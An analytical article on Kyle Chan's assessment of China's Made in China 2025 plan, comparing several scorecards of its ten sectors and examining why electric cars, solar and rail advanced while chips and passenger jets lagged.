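# Kyle Chan on Made in China 2025 and its results after ten years

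## What Made in China 2025 set out to do and how its results are judged

Made in China 2025 was a ten-year plan that the Chinese government issued in May 2015 to upgrade ten manufacturing sectors. Early in the plan's final year, the sociologist Kyle Chan (2025) judged in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that China had "succeeded or made significant progress in most of the target sectors". Other analysts rated the same sectors less favorably later that year. Their judgments differ from Chan's mostly because the analysts defined success differently.

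The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the plan. In 2015 China already made more goods than any other country, but the planners called its manufacturing "large but not strong" because it relied on foreign firms for core technologies and high-end equipment. They wanted to fix this with industrial policy, government action to change which industries a country has and how advanced they are. The ten sectors were next-generation information technology (chips, telecommunications equipment and software); computer-controlled machine tools and robots; aviation and space equipment; offshore engineering equipment and high-tech ships; advanced rail equipment; energy-saving and "new energy" vehicles, an official term that includes electric cars; electrical equipment, including solar and wind power; agricultural machinery; new materials; and biopharmaceuticals and high-performance medical devices.

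A general target across the sectors was for China to supply 40 percent of its own core components and key basic materials by 2020, and 70 percent by 2025. Targets for individual sectors were in a separate technical roadmap, usually called the Green Book, which an advisory body published later in 2015. Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian (2025) report in *Made in China 2025*, a research paper by staff of the commission that heard Chan, that the Green Book contained more than 250 targets, and that 48 academics and over 400 industry experts and representatives contributed to them. The government has said the Green Book is non-binding, but outside analysts mostly treat it as semi-official because a vice premier publicly endorsed it and its numbers are very specific.

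Those numbers caused trouble abroad. In 2018 the United States put tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods, citing industries in the plan, and Chinese officials began to play the name down. By 2019 it had disappeared from policy lists and major speeches, according to *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025), a Rhodium Group study for the US Chamber of Commerce. At the hearing where Chan testified, the economist Barry Naughton said that officials now pursue the same policy under the name "Manufacturing Superpower" (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Hearing on Made in China 2025*, 2025). He also said that newer roadmaps give more detail about what China still has to master but publish no numerical targets for it. Anyone judging the results therefore has to choose which edition of the Green Book to measure China against, and Blaugher and colleagues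 chose the first.

### Chan's verdict

Chan was a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton when he testified, and he joined the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, as a fellow in October 2025. He wrote his doctoral dissertation on China's high-speed rail programme. In a Brookings interview, *Meet new fellow Kyle Chan, China technology expert*, he describes rail as "a story about learning", in which Chinese train makers learned from foreign partners and then developed their own models. He says he came to see the same thing happening in solar cells, telecommunications equipment, AI and semiconductors. He started from one of China's clearest industrial successes, which is worth bearing in mind when he generalises.

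The hearing took place on 6 February 2025 before a commission that Congress created in 2000 and that advises it on policy. The first of three panels, billed as a scorecard, featured specialists on biotechnology, aviation and autonomous systems. Chan sat on the third panel, on how effective Beijing's approach to innovation had been, and did not grade individual sectors.

Chan said in a single sentence that most of the plan's sectors had "succeeded or made significant progress", and gave telecommunications equipment, industrial robotics, high-speed rail and clean energy as examples. This claim is weaker than it may seem, because the quoted phrase covers both industries that lead the world and industries that have come a long way but are still behind. "Most" could mean six sectors or nine. Some of the examples are also narrower than the plan's sectors: telecommunications equipment shares a sector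 with chips and software, where China is much weaker, and robots share one with machine tools.

Later in the testimony, Chan lists semiconductors, electric vehicles, batteries, shipbuilding and industrial robotics among the industries in which Chinese firms are "gaining ground or even dominating". He does not say which description fits which industry, but he is unlikely to have meant that China dominates chips, because a few pages later he names semiconductor manufacturing as a field where American firms are still dominant or competitive.

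Chan barely mentions aircraft in his written text. When Commissioner Michael Kuiken noted that he had not discussed aerospace and asked for his views, Chan said the industry had achieved some success, though not the dramatic success Beijing had hoped for, and compared its difficulties to those of chipmaking. The limited coverage in his text probably means little, since the commission had invited an aviation specialist for the first panel.

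### Four meanings of success

Success for Made in China 2025 could mean meeting the targets in China's own documents. It could also mean domestic substitution, in which Chinese firms and goods replace foreign firms and imports in the Chinese market. Two other measures are whether Chinese companies win a large share of the world market and whether they reach technological leadership, making products as advanced as anyone's.

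China's industrial robot industry can be judged a success or a failure depending on the measure used. Chinese firms held 18 percent of their home market in 2015 and about 52 percent in the first three quarters of 2024, according to the figures that Blaugher and colleagues use. This is a large gain in domestic substitution, and it is the evidence that Chan cites, but it falls short of the Green Book's target of 70 percent by 2025. China met its goal of having one or two of the world's top five robot makers, but only because the Chinese conglomerate Midea bought the German firm Kuka in 2016. The main home-grown makers each have less than 2 percent of world sales by value. China also still imports 70 percent of its actuators (the parts that move a robot's joints) and half of its advanced sensors.

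In agricultural machinery, domestic equipment has about 90 percent of the Chinese market, but foreign brands hold some 80 percent of high-end sales. In shipbuilding, five of the world's ten largest builders in 2024 were Chinese, but estimates of the share of a ship's key systems and equipment that comes from China range from 40 to 60 percent. The goals were 50 percent for systems and 80 percent for equipment.

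Domestic substitution also involves reducing both imports and reliance on foreign companies, and the first can happen without the second if a foreign company makes its product in China. Medical devices are the best example. Chinese hospitals came under growing pressure to buy domestic products, and foreign suppliers responded by moving production to China. One European company reportedly manufactures in China more than 90 percent of what it sells there. Boullenois and colleagues found that China had done better overall at reducing imports than dependence on foreign companies. The official position on which of the two matters is vague, perhaps on purpose. One executive told them that companies had been "quietly told" that local production could count towards self-sufficiency.

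Official targets are also a weak yardstick because meeting them depends as much on the planners' ambition as on the industry's performance. In shipbuilding and high-speed rail, the planners largely projected growth that was already under way. In semiconductors, they relied on forecasts that Blaugher and colleagues call overly optimistic. If China met its targets in the first two industries and missed them in semiconductors, that would be weak evidence of where it advanced further.

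### Two scorecards

Boullenois and colleagues considered the official targets somewhat arbitrary and graded each sector on four objectives they worded themselves: reducing dependence on imports, reducing dependence on foreign companies, technological leadership and global competitiveness. They picked at least two or three representative products for each sub-sector and combined trade, patent and market-share data with interviews and a survey of American companies. Each grade is an average across a sector's products and describes the sector's position as of 2023.

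A sector gets the top grade, "strong," on foreign companies only if it is fully self-sufficient. For a "strong" grade on global competitiveness, China must have more than 20 percent of the sector's world exports and at least one company in the global top ten. A "mixed" grade on global competitiveness means that the sector met neither the strong nor the weak conditions.

Blaugher and colleagues, writing in November 2025, checked selected targets from the 2015 Green Book for global market share, the share of products and parts sourced within China, and the development of particular technologies. The last column of the table counts their verdicts on individual targets, and the other columns give the Rhodium grades.

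| Sector | Imports | Foreign firms | Technology | Global competitiveness | Staff paper: met / mixed / missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail equipment | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | 1 / 0 / 1 |
| Electrical equipment | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | 1 / 1 / 0 |
| Agricultural machinery | Strong | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | 0 / 1 / 2 |
| Ships and offshore equipment | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Strong | 1 / 2 / 0 |
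| Information technology | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | 0 / 0 / 3 (chips only) |
| Energy-saving and new energy vehicles | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | 3 / 0 / 0 |
| Machine tools and robots | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Weak | 1 / 1 / 3 |
| New materials | No grade | Weak | Weak | Mixed | 2 unclear |
| Aviation and space | Weak | Weak | Weak | Mixed | 4 / 0 / 8 |
| Biopharma and medical devices | Weak | Weak | Mixed | Mixed | 3 / 0 / 2 |

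Rhodium concluded that the policy had driven substantial progress in building large industries, but that China still depended on foreigners for high-tech components and specialised imports. Only two of the ten sectors are strong throughout, but seven have no more than one weak grade, which is at least compatible with Chan's "most". Rhodium's tone is harsher largely because it graded where an industry stood in 2023, whereas "significant progress" describes how far it had moved. The grades also average over differences within a sector. Information technology is mixed because its grade combines China's lead in telecommunications equipment with its weakness in chips and operating systems, and Chan named only telecommunications equipment.

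The assessments largely agree about vehicles, although they appear to differ most in that row. Boullenois and colleagues graded a sector that includes fuel-efficient petrol cars and internet-connected cars as well as electric ones, and elsewhere in the same study they list electric vehicles among the products in which Chinese firms compete globally. Their requirement of full self-sufficiency lowers the grade further. Chan reported that foreign chipmakers supply over 90 percent of the semiconductors that Chinese carmakers need, so the industry could not score "strong" on foreign dependence however many cars it sold. The staff paper, which assessed sales, home market share and control of the supply chain for new energy vehicles, found all three targets met. Mischer, in *Made in China 2025*, a 2025 comment for the German think tank MERICS, also placed these vehicles in the top group with rail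 and green energy, but noted that advanced chips remained a problem.

The assessments conflict even less on aerospace, which Chan never named as a success. Rhodium's three weak grades fit his answer to Kuiken. The staff paper separates aviation, where China missed all seven targets, from space, where it met four of five.

In their staff paper, Blaugher and colleagues conclude that China broadly met its goals in about half of the sectors, namely vehicles, electrical equipment, ships, space equipment, and biopharmaceuticals with medical devices. That count treats space as a separate sector, though the plan groups it with aircraft. The medical sector counts as a success because of its drugs, since China missed two of its three targets for devices. Across all sectors, the paper judges 14 targets met, 5 mixed, 19 missed and 2 unclear. The *South China Morning Post*, by contrast, reported in 2024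 that China had achieved 86 percent of some 260 targets. The gap most likely comes from which targets were counted, and neither figure deserves much weight by itself. The newspaper tallied the whole list, while the commission's staff picked 40 targets that bear mostly on market share and foreign dependence, including seven from aviation.

The staff were more impressed by China's progress than by the number of targets it met. They found significant gains in most of the sectors where China fell short, and they concluded overall, as Chan does, that a decade of state support had left China more innovative and further up the value chain.

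These grades don't measure how much the plan itself caused. China had largely reached its goals in high-speed rail by 2015, so the four strong grades for that sector mostly reflect earlier policy. Blaugher and colleagues make the same point about China's path to dominance in ships and electrical equipment. Chan attributes the advance of Chinese firms in large part to programmes like Made in China 2025. But Boullenois and colleagues found that government grants to listed companies rose at least as much outside the targeted sectors as inside them, although tax breaks followed the plan more closely.

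The grades also leave out what the effort cost. Rhodium's researchers describe "profound waste" as local governments duplicated one another's projects, in a decade when China's productivity growth stagnated. Chan also calls the process frequently wasteful and inefficient, but he says Beijing considers the waste justified by the overall progress.

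## Why electric cars, batteries, solar and rail succeeded

Chan thinks people often reduce Chinese industrial policy to tariffs and subsidies. In his testimony, he listed many other tools, including state bank loans, help with land, poaching foreign talent and industrial espionage. He considers three features distinctive and effective: China acquires technology from foreign companies, changes strategy when something fails, and helps its companies expand abroad. He illustrated these features with the histories of particular industries but did not compare industries that had them with those that didn't. The histories are therefore good evidence of how Chinese companies caught up, but weaker evidence of how much each feature contributed.

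### Learning from foreign companies

China has often let foreign companies sell there only if they produce locally and share know-how. The Chinese name for this practice translates as "market access in exchange for technology". Many companies had to form a joint venture, a business co-owned with a Chinese partner.

In high-speed rail, the Ministry of Railways arranged partnerships between foreign train makers, such as Siemens of Germany and Alstom of France, and Chinese ones, such as Changchun Railway Vehicles and Qingdao Sifang. The foreign companies taught their partners to build high-speed trains in return for a share of what China promised would be a once-in-a-century market. China later merged its train makers into a single state-owned group, CRRC, which makes models that China claims as its own designs. In 2017, Siemens and Alstom agreed to merge their train businesses, partly to counter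 CRRC.

The promised market for trains was huge. China had 417 miles of high-speed line in 2008 and more than 12,000 by 2015, according to Blaugher and colleagues. A single ministry buying trains on that scale could probably get better terms than many separate customers.

Tesla's know-how spread through its suppliers and staff. In 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, agreed with Shanghai's government to build a plant there, and the city pressed the company to work with Chinese suppliers. Tesla worked with the Chinese firm LK Group and its Italian subsidiary, Idra, to develop the "giga press," a huge machine that casts large aluminum car parts. It made key components cheaper and faster to produce, and Chinese carmakers soon installed similar machines, some from LK. A Tesla executive said in 2022 that the plant had localized over 95 percent of its supply chain. Chan adds that Tesla trained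 a generation of Chinese managers, engineers and technicians.

The Tesla case supports a narrower claim than the rail case does. Chan told the hearing that China's electric car industry was already expanding rapidly when Tesla arrived, so Tesla's plant can explain only why the industry then grew faster. Tesla also developed the giga press jointly with a Chinese-owned supplier, which means China already had companies capable of such work.

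In *Kyle Chan on China's industrial dynamics*, a 2026 interview with Pranav Manie, Chan made a similar point about technology transfer in general. He said foreign companies knew what they were agreeing to in these deals and never gave away their "crown jewels", such as signalling software for trains. He thinks technology transfer works when a government has bargaining power over foreign companies and has invested enough in its own science and engineering to absorb what they share.

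### Solar's change of customers

Chan's main example of adapting to events abroad is solar power. Germany and several other European countries began to subsidise it heavily in the 1990s. Meanwhile, equipment makers in Germany, Japan and the United States started selling complete solar production lines with technical support teams, so Chinese companies could buy the machines and much of the knowledge on the open market. Yingli and Suntech did this with help from their local governments and quickly expanded production for European customers.

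European governments cut their support for solar power after the 2008 financial crisis, and the United States and the European Union later put tariffs on Chinese panels. China's solar industry thus lost its main source of growth. The central government responded with a wave of state loans, particularly from the China Development Bank, and with large programmes to install solar power at home, which gave the industry a new source of growth.

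European subsidies created much of the early demand for solar panels, foreign toolmakers supplied the equipment, and local governments backed the Chinese companies. Beijing's role came fairly late, when the market collapsed and the central government kept the existing industry going. Chinese companies now have at least 80 percent of the market at each stage of the solar supply chain, according to Blaugher and colleagues, compared with 47 percent of world solar manufacturing in 2015. Chan told the hearing that China also makes the machines that make the panels.

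### How a failed car policy led to electric cars

China's first car policy, in the 1950s, relied on state-run factories and Soviet help and produced few cars. Beijing turned to joint ventures in the 1980s, starting with one between Beijing Auto and American Motors in 1984. By 2000 there were over 70 joint ventures making cars and more than 500 making parts. Production rose, but critics in China said the policy had enriched foreign carmakers without creating independent Chinese brands. New companies such as Geely and Chery entered the industry in the late 1990s with local government backing. Beijing at first regarded them as "unauthorized" and only gradually began to support them.

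Chan told Manie that engine technology was a key barrier and that the foreign partners in the joint ventures had withheld it. Electric cars offered a way around this barrier. In 2007 Wan Gang, a former Audi engineer who had become minister of science and technology, led a campaign to develop them and leapfrog the established carmakers.

China did not settle on one technology at the start. It supported battery-powered cars, hybrids and vehicles that run on fuel cells. It also worked on demand:

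- Subsidies made electric cars cheaper for consumers.
- Local governments bought electric buses and taxis for public fleets.
- Beijing, Shanghai and other large cities, which restricted driving by licence plate to reduce pollution and congestion, gave electric vehicles valuable exemptions.
- Regulations and subsidies supported charging stations.

Public and private spending on research, particularly on batteries, supported all of this. Between 2015 and 2019 the central government also required electric cars to have Chinese-made batteries to qualify for subsidies.

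Officials changed the subsidies over time. Naughton told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that early payments to manufacturers had been very expensive and not very effective. Later programmes paid consumers, and paid sellers only if they met technical benchmarks. Waste then declined. Naughton's account is useful support for Chan's point about adaptability because Naughton is more skeptical of the policy overall than Chan.

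The results came late and then very quickly. In 2020, buyers in China bought 1.1 million of the 3 million electric cars sold worldwide. BYD, which began as a battery maker, sold about 69,000 electric and hybrid vehicles in 2015 and nearly 4.3 million in 2024. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), electric cars made up nearly 55 percent of all car sales in China in 2025. China made nearly 75 percent of the world's electric cars and over 80 percent of its battery cells that year, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). Chinese carmakers' share of world electric car sales was lower, at 60 percent, partly because foreign companies such as Tesla also build cars in China.

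### From the home market to foreign markets

Chan says China's industrial upgrading affects foreign competitors in two phases. The first is domestic substitution. BYD and Geely, for example, are squeezing General Motors, Volkswagen and Toyota out of China's car market. This helps Chinese companies grow and takes away one of their foreign competitors' largest and fastest-growing markets. In the second phase, the Chinese companies compete abroad with the scale and low costs they achieved at home.

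Chan thinks companies that succeed in China may still struggle abroad. Many foreign customers associate Chinese goods with poor quality. Chinese companies lose the political support they had at home and often face governments that protect their own industries, especially ones that employ many people, such as carmaking. Governments also worry about security risks from Chinese technology. The United States has effectively shut out Chinese electric cars, while Thailand, Hungary and Morocco have sought Chinese factories. The European Union, Brazil and Turkey have used tariffs to push Chinese carmakers to produce locally.

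Beijing has tailored its response to each market. It told carmakers to avoid investing in EU countries that had voted for tariffs, and to keep core electric car technology in China. Chan advised the United States to demand technology from Chinese battery and car companies in return for market access. When the commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, asked whether the Chinese were "too smart for that", Chan conceded that efforts to limit such sharing were already under way.

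In rail, China's progress in replacing imports did not lead to export growth. Its imports of railway equipment and components fell 62 percent between 2015 and 2023, but its rail exports also fell, from $5.4 billion to $3.8 billion. Overseas sales were 16 percent of the industry's total, against a 2025 target of 40 percent. Blaugher and colleagues attribute this to rapid construction at home, which left the industry unable to grow internationally. Construction is now slowing, so the next few years should better show whether CRRC can win customers abroad.

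Electric cars have done much better, though the latest export figures are hard to interpret. Naughton said at the hearing that electric car exports had not grown in 2024, and took this as a sign that other countries would not accept them. Exports then doubled in 2025, to over 2.5 million, and rose by more than 120 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the IEA's *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026). But total car sales in China fell by over 20 percent in the same six months, which gave manufacturers a strong reason to ship cars elsewhere. Over 1 million electric cars exported in the previous 18 months had not been recorded as sales abroad. Some were presumably still in transit, but the IEA thinks the number is too large for shipping times alone to explain.

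### Industries that reinforce one another

Chan's three features treat industries mostly one at a time. In *China's overlapping tech-industrial ecosystems* (2025), an issue of his newsletter *High Capacity*, he argues that China's strength in any one industry also depends on its strength in neighboring ones. He names four channels:

- **Supply:** a new industry can buy parts from existing domestic suppliers and work with them directly to adapt the parts.
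- **Demand:** domestic manufacturers provide a ready market for a new supplier.
- **Technology:** skills carry over. A company that can make inverters, which convert electric current, can use that skill in solar power, electric cars, railways and telecommunications equipment.
- **Scale:** a component that several industries use can be made in larger volumes and at lower cost.

China already made lithium batteries on a large scale for phones and computers, which gave BYD and its rival CATL an advantage when they began to make car batteries. Carmakers' orders then increased the battery companies' volume and manufacturing experience. The same companies can now sell batteries to store power from solar plants, and CATL has over 40 percent of the world market for energy storage systems. Chan calls this two-way growth "industrial coevolution". *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025), a chapter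 of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report, later adopted much the same idea, describing an "industrial commons" that companies in many sectors can draw from.

The old car policy failed by its own standard, because its joint ventures did not produce strong Chinese brands. But they helped to build a large parts industry, which contributed to the success of electric cars twenty years later by supplying their brakes, seats and air conditioning.

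Electric cars, batteries and solar panels share companies, customers and skills, so their successes are not independent. They provide less evidence that the same policies would work in an unrelated industry than three separate successes would. Chan's argument that these industries helped each other grow is plausible, and he gives many examples, but neither he nor the commission measures how much of the growth in one industry came from another.

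### How much the plan explains

Like rail, the electric car, solar and wind industries had a head start on the plan. Wan Gang's electric car campaign and the rescue of the solar industry came years before 2015. In wind power, Chinese manufacturers had already taken over 95 percent of their home market by the year the plan came out. Blaugher and colleagues think Made in China 2025 most clearly helped solar, where the Chinese share rose sharply during the plan. Electric car sales also took off in those years, but that could be either a delayed result of the 2007 campaign or an effect of the plan.

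Lee Branstetter and Guangwei Li tried to isolate the plan's effect in a 2024 study of listed Chinese companies. The targeted companies were already more productive and more subsidized than the comparison group, according to a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research group on China's economy. After the plan began, they received more subsidies for innovation, though not more in total, and spent a larger share of their resources on research. Branstetter and Li found little statistical evidence that the companies' productivity improved, and the summary reports no clear gain in patents.

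This is the most direct evidence against giving the plan much credit, but it is not conclusive. It covers only listed companies, and if Chan is right that industries reinforce one another, some of the benefits may have gone to suppliers and customers in the comparison group, which would make the plan look less effective than it was. There is also little other research to check the result against. Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau (2026) write in *Industrial policy and technology linkages* that systematic study of China's industrial policy "is still in its infancy".

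Naughton told the hearing that many of China's industrial successes owe more to a strong market and an entrepreneurial culture than to industrial policy. He said the electric car industry grew out of a dense network of local battery and component makers, and "the main impetus for the actual technological solutions came from private entrepreneurs". Government support brought many companies into the industry, and they then competed in what he called a tournament, which only the fastest survived. The winners kept cutting their costs as they produced more.

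Chan and Naughton's views are closer than this may suggest. Naughton credits the government with educating engineers and with supporting electric cars for almost twenty years, although for about sixteen of them nobody could be sure the policy would work. Chan emphasizes competition among local governments and companies, and the role of outsiders like Geely and Chery. Naughton told the commission that he would stress the market "a little bit more" than the other witnesses. Their evidence suggests that the state sustained funding and demand through a long unprofitable period while companies worked out how to make good, cheap products. Neither witness can say how well the companies would have done without that support.

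Chan has since put more weight on persistence. In March 2026 he published *China's technology long game*, a study of China's Five-Year Plans, the documents in which the government sets its economic priorities. He traces the clean energy boom back to the plan for 1981–1985, and finds "new-type fuel vehicles" in the plan for 2006–2010. He finds it remarkable that China paid sustained attention to the same obviously important technologies while its strategies changed, and does not credit "some hundred-year master plan for technological supremacy". He told Manie that electric cars were "a bet", which China kept making partly because it worried about its dependence on imported oil.

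On this account, Made in China 2025 was one stage in a much longer effort. But persistence alone cannot explain why these industries succeeded, because China has had less success with semiconductors and passenger aircraft, which it has pursued ever since they were priorities in a 1978 technology plan that Chan cites. The Five-Year Plans also show what officials wanted more reliably than what their policies achieved.

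### Waste, price wars and overcapacity

Naughton estimated that missteps and "enormous waste" in the support for electric cars had cost tens of billions of dollars over a decade. Chan had conceded in his testimony that trial and error was wasteful. He was blunter in a 2025 interview with The Wire China, *Kyle Chan on What We Need to Know About China's Industrial Policy*, where he spoke of "a tremendous amount of waste" and of "amateur hour" in local government investment. He compared the result to the bubbles that form in market economies when investors rush into a promising industry.

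Much of the waste comes from the same local competition that Chan credits for the successes. Local officials improve their chances of promotion by attracting new factories in priority industries. Each has reason to want an electric car or battery plant, and together they create more capacity than the market needs. Companies keep expanding, hoping a friendly local government will bail them out. *Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025) also documents industry-wide overcapacity and inefficiently located production.

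The resulting price wars help buyers but hurt most producers. Blaugher and colleagues report that most Chinese electric car and battery companies are unprofitable, and that past government support has kept struggling ones in business. Chan says companies in solar, batteries, wind and electric cars have often had little or no profit margin and very little to spend on research. If that continues, overcapacity could weaken the innovation the policy is meant to encourage.

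Beijing has tried to restrain what it calls "vicious competition", but Chan told Manie that it has its foot "on the gas and the brake at the same time". It tells local governments to invest in priority industries and then warns them not to overinvest. Foreign companies are hurt too, because repeated swings in prices and volumes make it hard for private firms without state support to stay in business. Chinese companies may therefore have won large market shares partly by surviving losses that drove competitors out, as well as by making better or cheaper products.

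## Why semiconductors and aircraft lagged

Chan gives the same explanation for the lag in chips and aircraft. He told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that newcomers to both industries need core technologies and manufacturing equipment that a few established companies control. He called these bottlenecks. They can be components such as jet engines, machines such as the most advanced chipmaking equipment, or skills.

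Naughton's explanation at the same hearing had more to do with Chinese organizations than with foreign ones. He said China's biggest successes came in industries with fairly low barriers to entry. Many companies could start making batteries, solar panels or electric cars, which made the tournament he described possible. A modern chip plant is much harder to start because the owner has to install an enormous range of equipment at once and coordinate many activities precisely, and staff learn much of the work only by doing it. The government or companies it sponsors therefore have to do the job, and Naughton doubts that China generally has the detailed management skills for it.

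Both explanations could be true. If foreign control of technology is the main obstacle, China should catch up fairly quickly once it has the missing machines and know-how. If the main obstacle is coordination, China could own the machines and still struggle to run them.

### Rail and space as test cases

High-speed rail is a difficult case for both explanations. Trains are complex, a single ministry directed the effort, and only a few foreign companies had the technology, yet China caught up. Naughton's explanation can partly account for this, because the state did not rely on one company from the start. In *Huawei the Hydra* (Phenomenal World, 2025), a review of Eva Dou's *House of Huawei*, Chan names rail among the industries in which Beijing practiced "managed competition", letting a few strong companies compete under supervision. An earlier example was telecommunications equipment. Great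 Dragon, the government's chosen champion, fell behind because of software problems, but Huawei, ZTE and Datang were still competing. China has no such alternatives to the state-owned company COMAC, its only maker of large passenger jets.

Chan's explanation has to account for why foreign train makers shared so much technology when other incumbents did not. For chips, Blaugher and colleagues argue that China's export factories depended on foreign suppliers, so officials were unwilling to shut out chipmakers that refused to share their advanced technology. Jet engines look similar, and evidently a large market gives a government little leverage over sellers it cannot do without. China took 22 percent of the world's large jet deliveries at its peak, but all three Western makers of commercial engines refused to transfer any meaningful design or production technology.

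Naughton named the space program as a possible exception to his argument. State-owned companies did most of the work, because China opened the sector to private firms only in 2014. China completed its BeiDou satellite navigation system in 2020, put a rover on Mars in 2021 and finished a space station in 2022, two years late. Naughton cautions that secrecy makes it hard to generalize from the program. Still, the program is good evidence that Chinese state organizations can coordinate some extremely complex projects.

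But the main customer for a space program is the state, which can tolerate high costs. Chinese launches still cost more than SpaceX's. China also makes good military jet engines, according to Blaugher and colleagues, but has yet to bring a commercial one into service. Cost may explain the pattern better than complexity does, though neither Chan nor Naughton makes this point. China has struggled most with products that are very hard to make and must also be cheap to produce or run.

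### State money and the chip targets

China had tried several ways of building a chip industry before Made in China 2025. Chan lists joint ventures, such as Huahong's with the Japanese company NEC, and efforts to hire engineers from rivals. SMIC, now China's leading contract chipmaker, recruited from TSMC, the Taiwanese world leader. In 2014 the government adopted a policy of building a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. State-backed funds began investing heavily in chips the same year. By 2024, state-led investment had passed $150 billion, roughly three times what the United States earmarked for chip production under its CHIPS and Science Act.

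Chan recounts a series of prominent bankruptcies in the chip industry, including major fraud cases, after which China's main planning agency tried to rein in what it called a "chaotic" industry. Naughton adds that the largest state chip fund faced corruption allegations, and that a government bureaucrat replaced the head of the agency managing it. Support for electric cars was also wasteful, but it produced companies that could compete. Naughton wrote that in chips China "has repeatedly failed to create new national champions at scale". That seems a little harsh on SMIC, which became the world's third-largest contract chipmaker in early 2024, though with only 6 percent of the industry's revenue.

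The 2015 Green Book projected that Chinese companies would supply half of China's chips and half of its chipmaking equipment by 2020. They supplied 16.6 percent of the chips that year, and only 16 percent of the equipment by late 2024. The Green Book also projected a world market share of over 14 percent by 2020, but China accounted for 11 percent of the industry's value added in 2022. That figure somewhat understates China's role because much of its work is in low-value steps such as assembly and testing. Blaugher and colleagues expected Chinese manufacturers to supply about 30 percent of the country's chips by the end of 2025.

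These totals hide very fast growth in mature chips, those made with processes of 28 nanometers or larger. (The number labels a generation of technology, and smaller means newer.) China's share of world capacity for mature logic chips, which process information, rose from 19 percent in 2015 to 33 percent in 2023. Its capacity for mature chips overall grew more than four times faster than world demand. Powerchip, a Taiwanese manufacturer, has said it is moving into AI-related products because of Chinese competition. Some analysts expect China to become self-sufficient in mature chips by 2030.

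Chinese carmakers continued to depend heavily on foreign chips even as the industry ministry pushed them to buy domestic ones, which shows that capacity isn't enough. Cars use many mature chips, so a lack of the most advanced chipmaking machines can't fully explain this dependence. Chan says only that carmakers had been reluctant to reduce it. They may have trusted their existing suppliers more, as Chinese buyers of high-end farm machinery do.

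### Why lithography machines matter

In the most advanced chips, China's main problem is lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns on silicon wafers with light. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which they generate by vaporizing 50,000 droplets of tin per second with a laser. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which cost $150 million to $400 million each. The Dutch government has banned their export to China since 2019, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

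Chinese chipmakers have made do with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a much longer wavelength, 193 nanometers. The better ones print finer detail by putting a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer. ASML supplies 90 percent of those as well. For still finer patterns, a chipmaker can expose the same layer two, three or four times, a technique called multi-patterning. A 7-nanometer chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen of its layers need multi-patterning. SMIC was selling 7-nanometer chips by 2022 despite having no EUV machines.

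The repeated exposures take time and cause defects. AEI estimates that Chinese plants need one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC. It puts the cost of SMIC's 5-nanometer process at 40 to 50 percent above TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent, meaning as few as one chip in five works. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also describes poor yields at 7 nanometers and attributes them to immature processes, export controls and the large size of AI chips. Such outside estimates are rough. According to an article in American Affairs, China's chip industry association has warned insiders not to give technical information to the media or outside consultants.

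As of April 2026, AEI put China's capacity at only 1 to 2 percent of the US-led chip industry's, but expected it to grow quickly. By its estimate, Chinese companies bought about 90 of the better DUV machines in 2024 alone, enough to process several million wafers of 7-nanometer-class chips. AEI thinks all of China's DUV machines together could almost certainly print the 1.6 million AI chips that Huawei wanted for 2026. This is a rough calculation by advocates of tighter controls. It starts from each machine's theoretical maximum output, and Chinese companies also need these machines to make mature chips. Huawei's past sales don't help check the estimate, because most of the 800,000 AI processors the company reportedly shipped in 2025 used wafers that TSMC had made before US sanctions took effect.

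### Huawei as coordinator

Huawei, best known for telecommunications equipment and phones, now leads much of the effort to close the gap. In May 2019 the United States put it on a blacklist that cut it off from American chips and software, and later sanctions stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips. Huawei sold its Honor phone business in response, and its revenue fell 27 percent in the year after the sale. But it had stockpiled two years' worth of chips, and its design unit had been working on replacements for years. In August 2023 it released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometer processor that SMIC had made on DUV machines.

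Chan writes that the government has given Huawei the job of making China's entire chip supply chain self-sufficient. The company is trying to develop a replacement for ASML's EUV machines, and it sends engineers and managers to solve production problems at other firms. Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess* reports that Huawei's chip design unit sent an "elite task force" to SJ Semiconductor to help it improve its packaging of AI chips.

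Naughton takes Huawei's role as indirect evidence that the government cannot coordinate the industry itself. This supports his explanation of the lag, but it also suggests that China might overcome the lag if Huawei can do the coordinating instead. Higher yields at SMIC would be better evidence of successful coordination than another new phone.

### COMAC's C919

China began investing heavily in a jetliner industry in the 1970s. Its first attempt, the Y-10, was a copy of the Boeing 707. It flew in 1980 but never got beyond two prototypes. Several projects with European partners in the 1980s and 1990s also failed. China built 35 McDonnell Douglas MD-80s under license, but its own airlines refused five of them. In 2008 the government created COMAC to build the C919, a jet with 150 to 170 seats that competes with the Airbus A320neo and the Boeing 737 MAX.

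Richard Aboulafia, an aviation consultant who testified on the hearing's first panel, called the C919 a significant achievement because everyone else who tried to join Airbus and Boeing had failed. He counts the plan's main aviation goal, to speed up the development of large aircraft, as achieved. Blaugher and colleagues mark it as missed because COMAC delivered its first C919 in 2023 rather than by 2020. COMAC delivered 10 to 13 C919s in 2024, depending on the source. That met about 7 percent of Chinese demand, against a target of 10 percent for 2025. Airbus delivered 766 jets in 2024. COMAC hoped to deliver 50 C919s by 2026 and eventually 120 a year.

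The C919's engines come from CFM, a joint venture between America's General Electric and France's Safran, and Western companies or their joint ventures also supply most of its other systems. Aboulafia suspects that many suppliers offered slightly dated technology because they feared creating a competitor, though he concedes there is no clear proof. COMAC could also choose only among suppliers willing to share technology. If he is right, trading market access for technology, which worked well in rail, made the C919 a worse plane.

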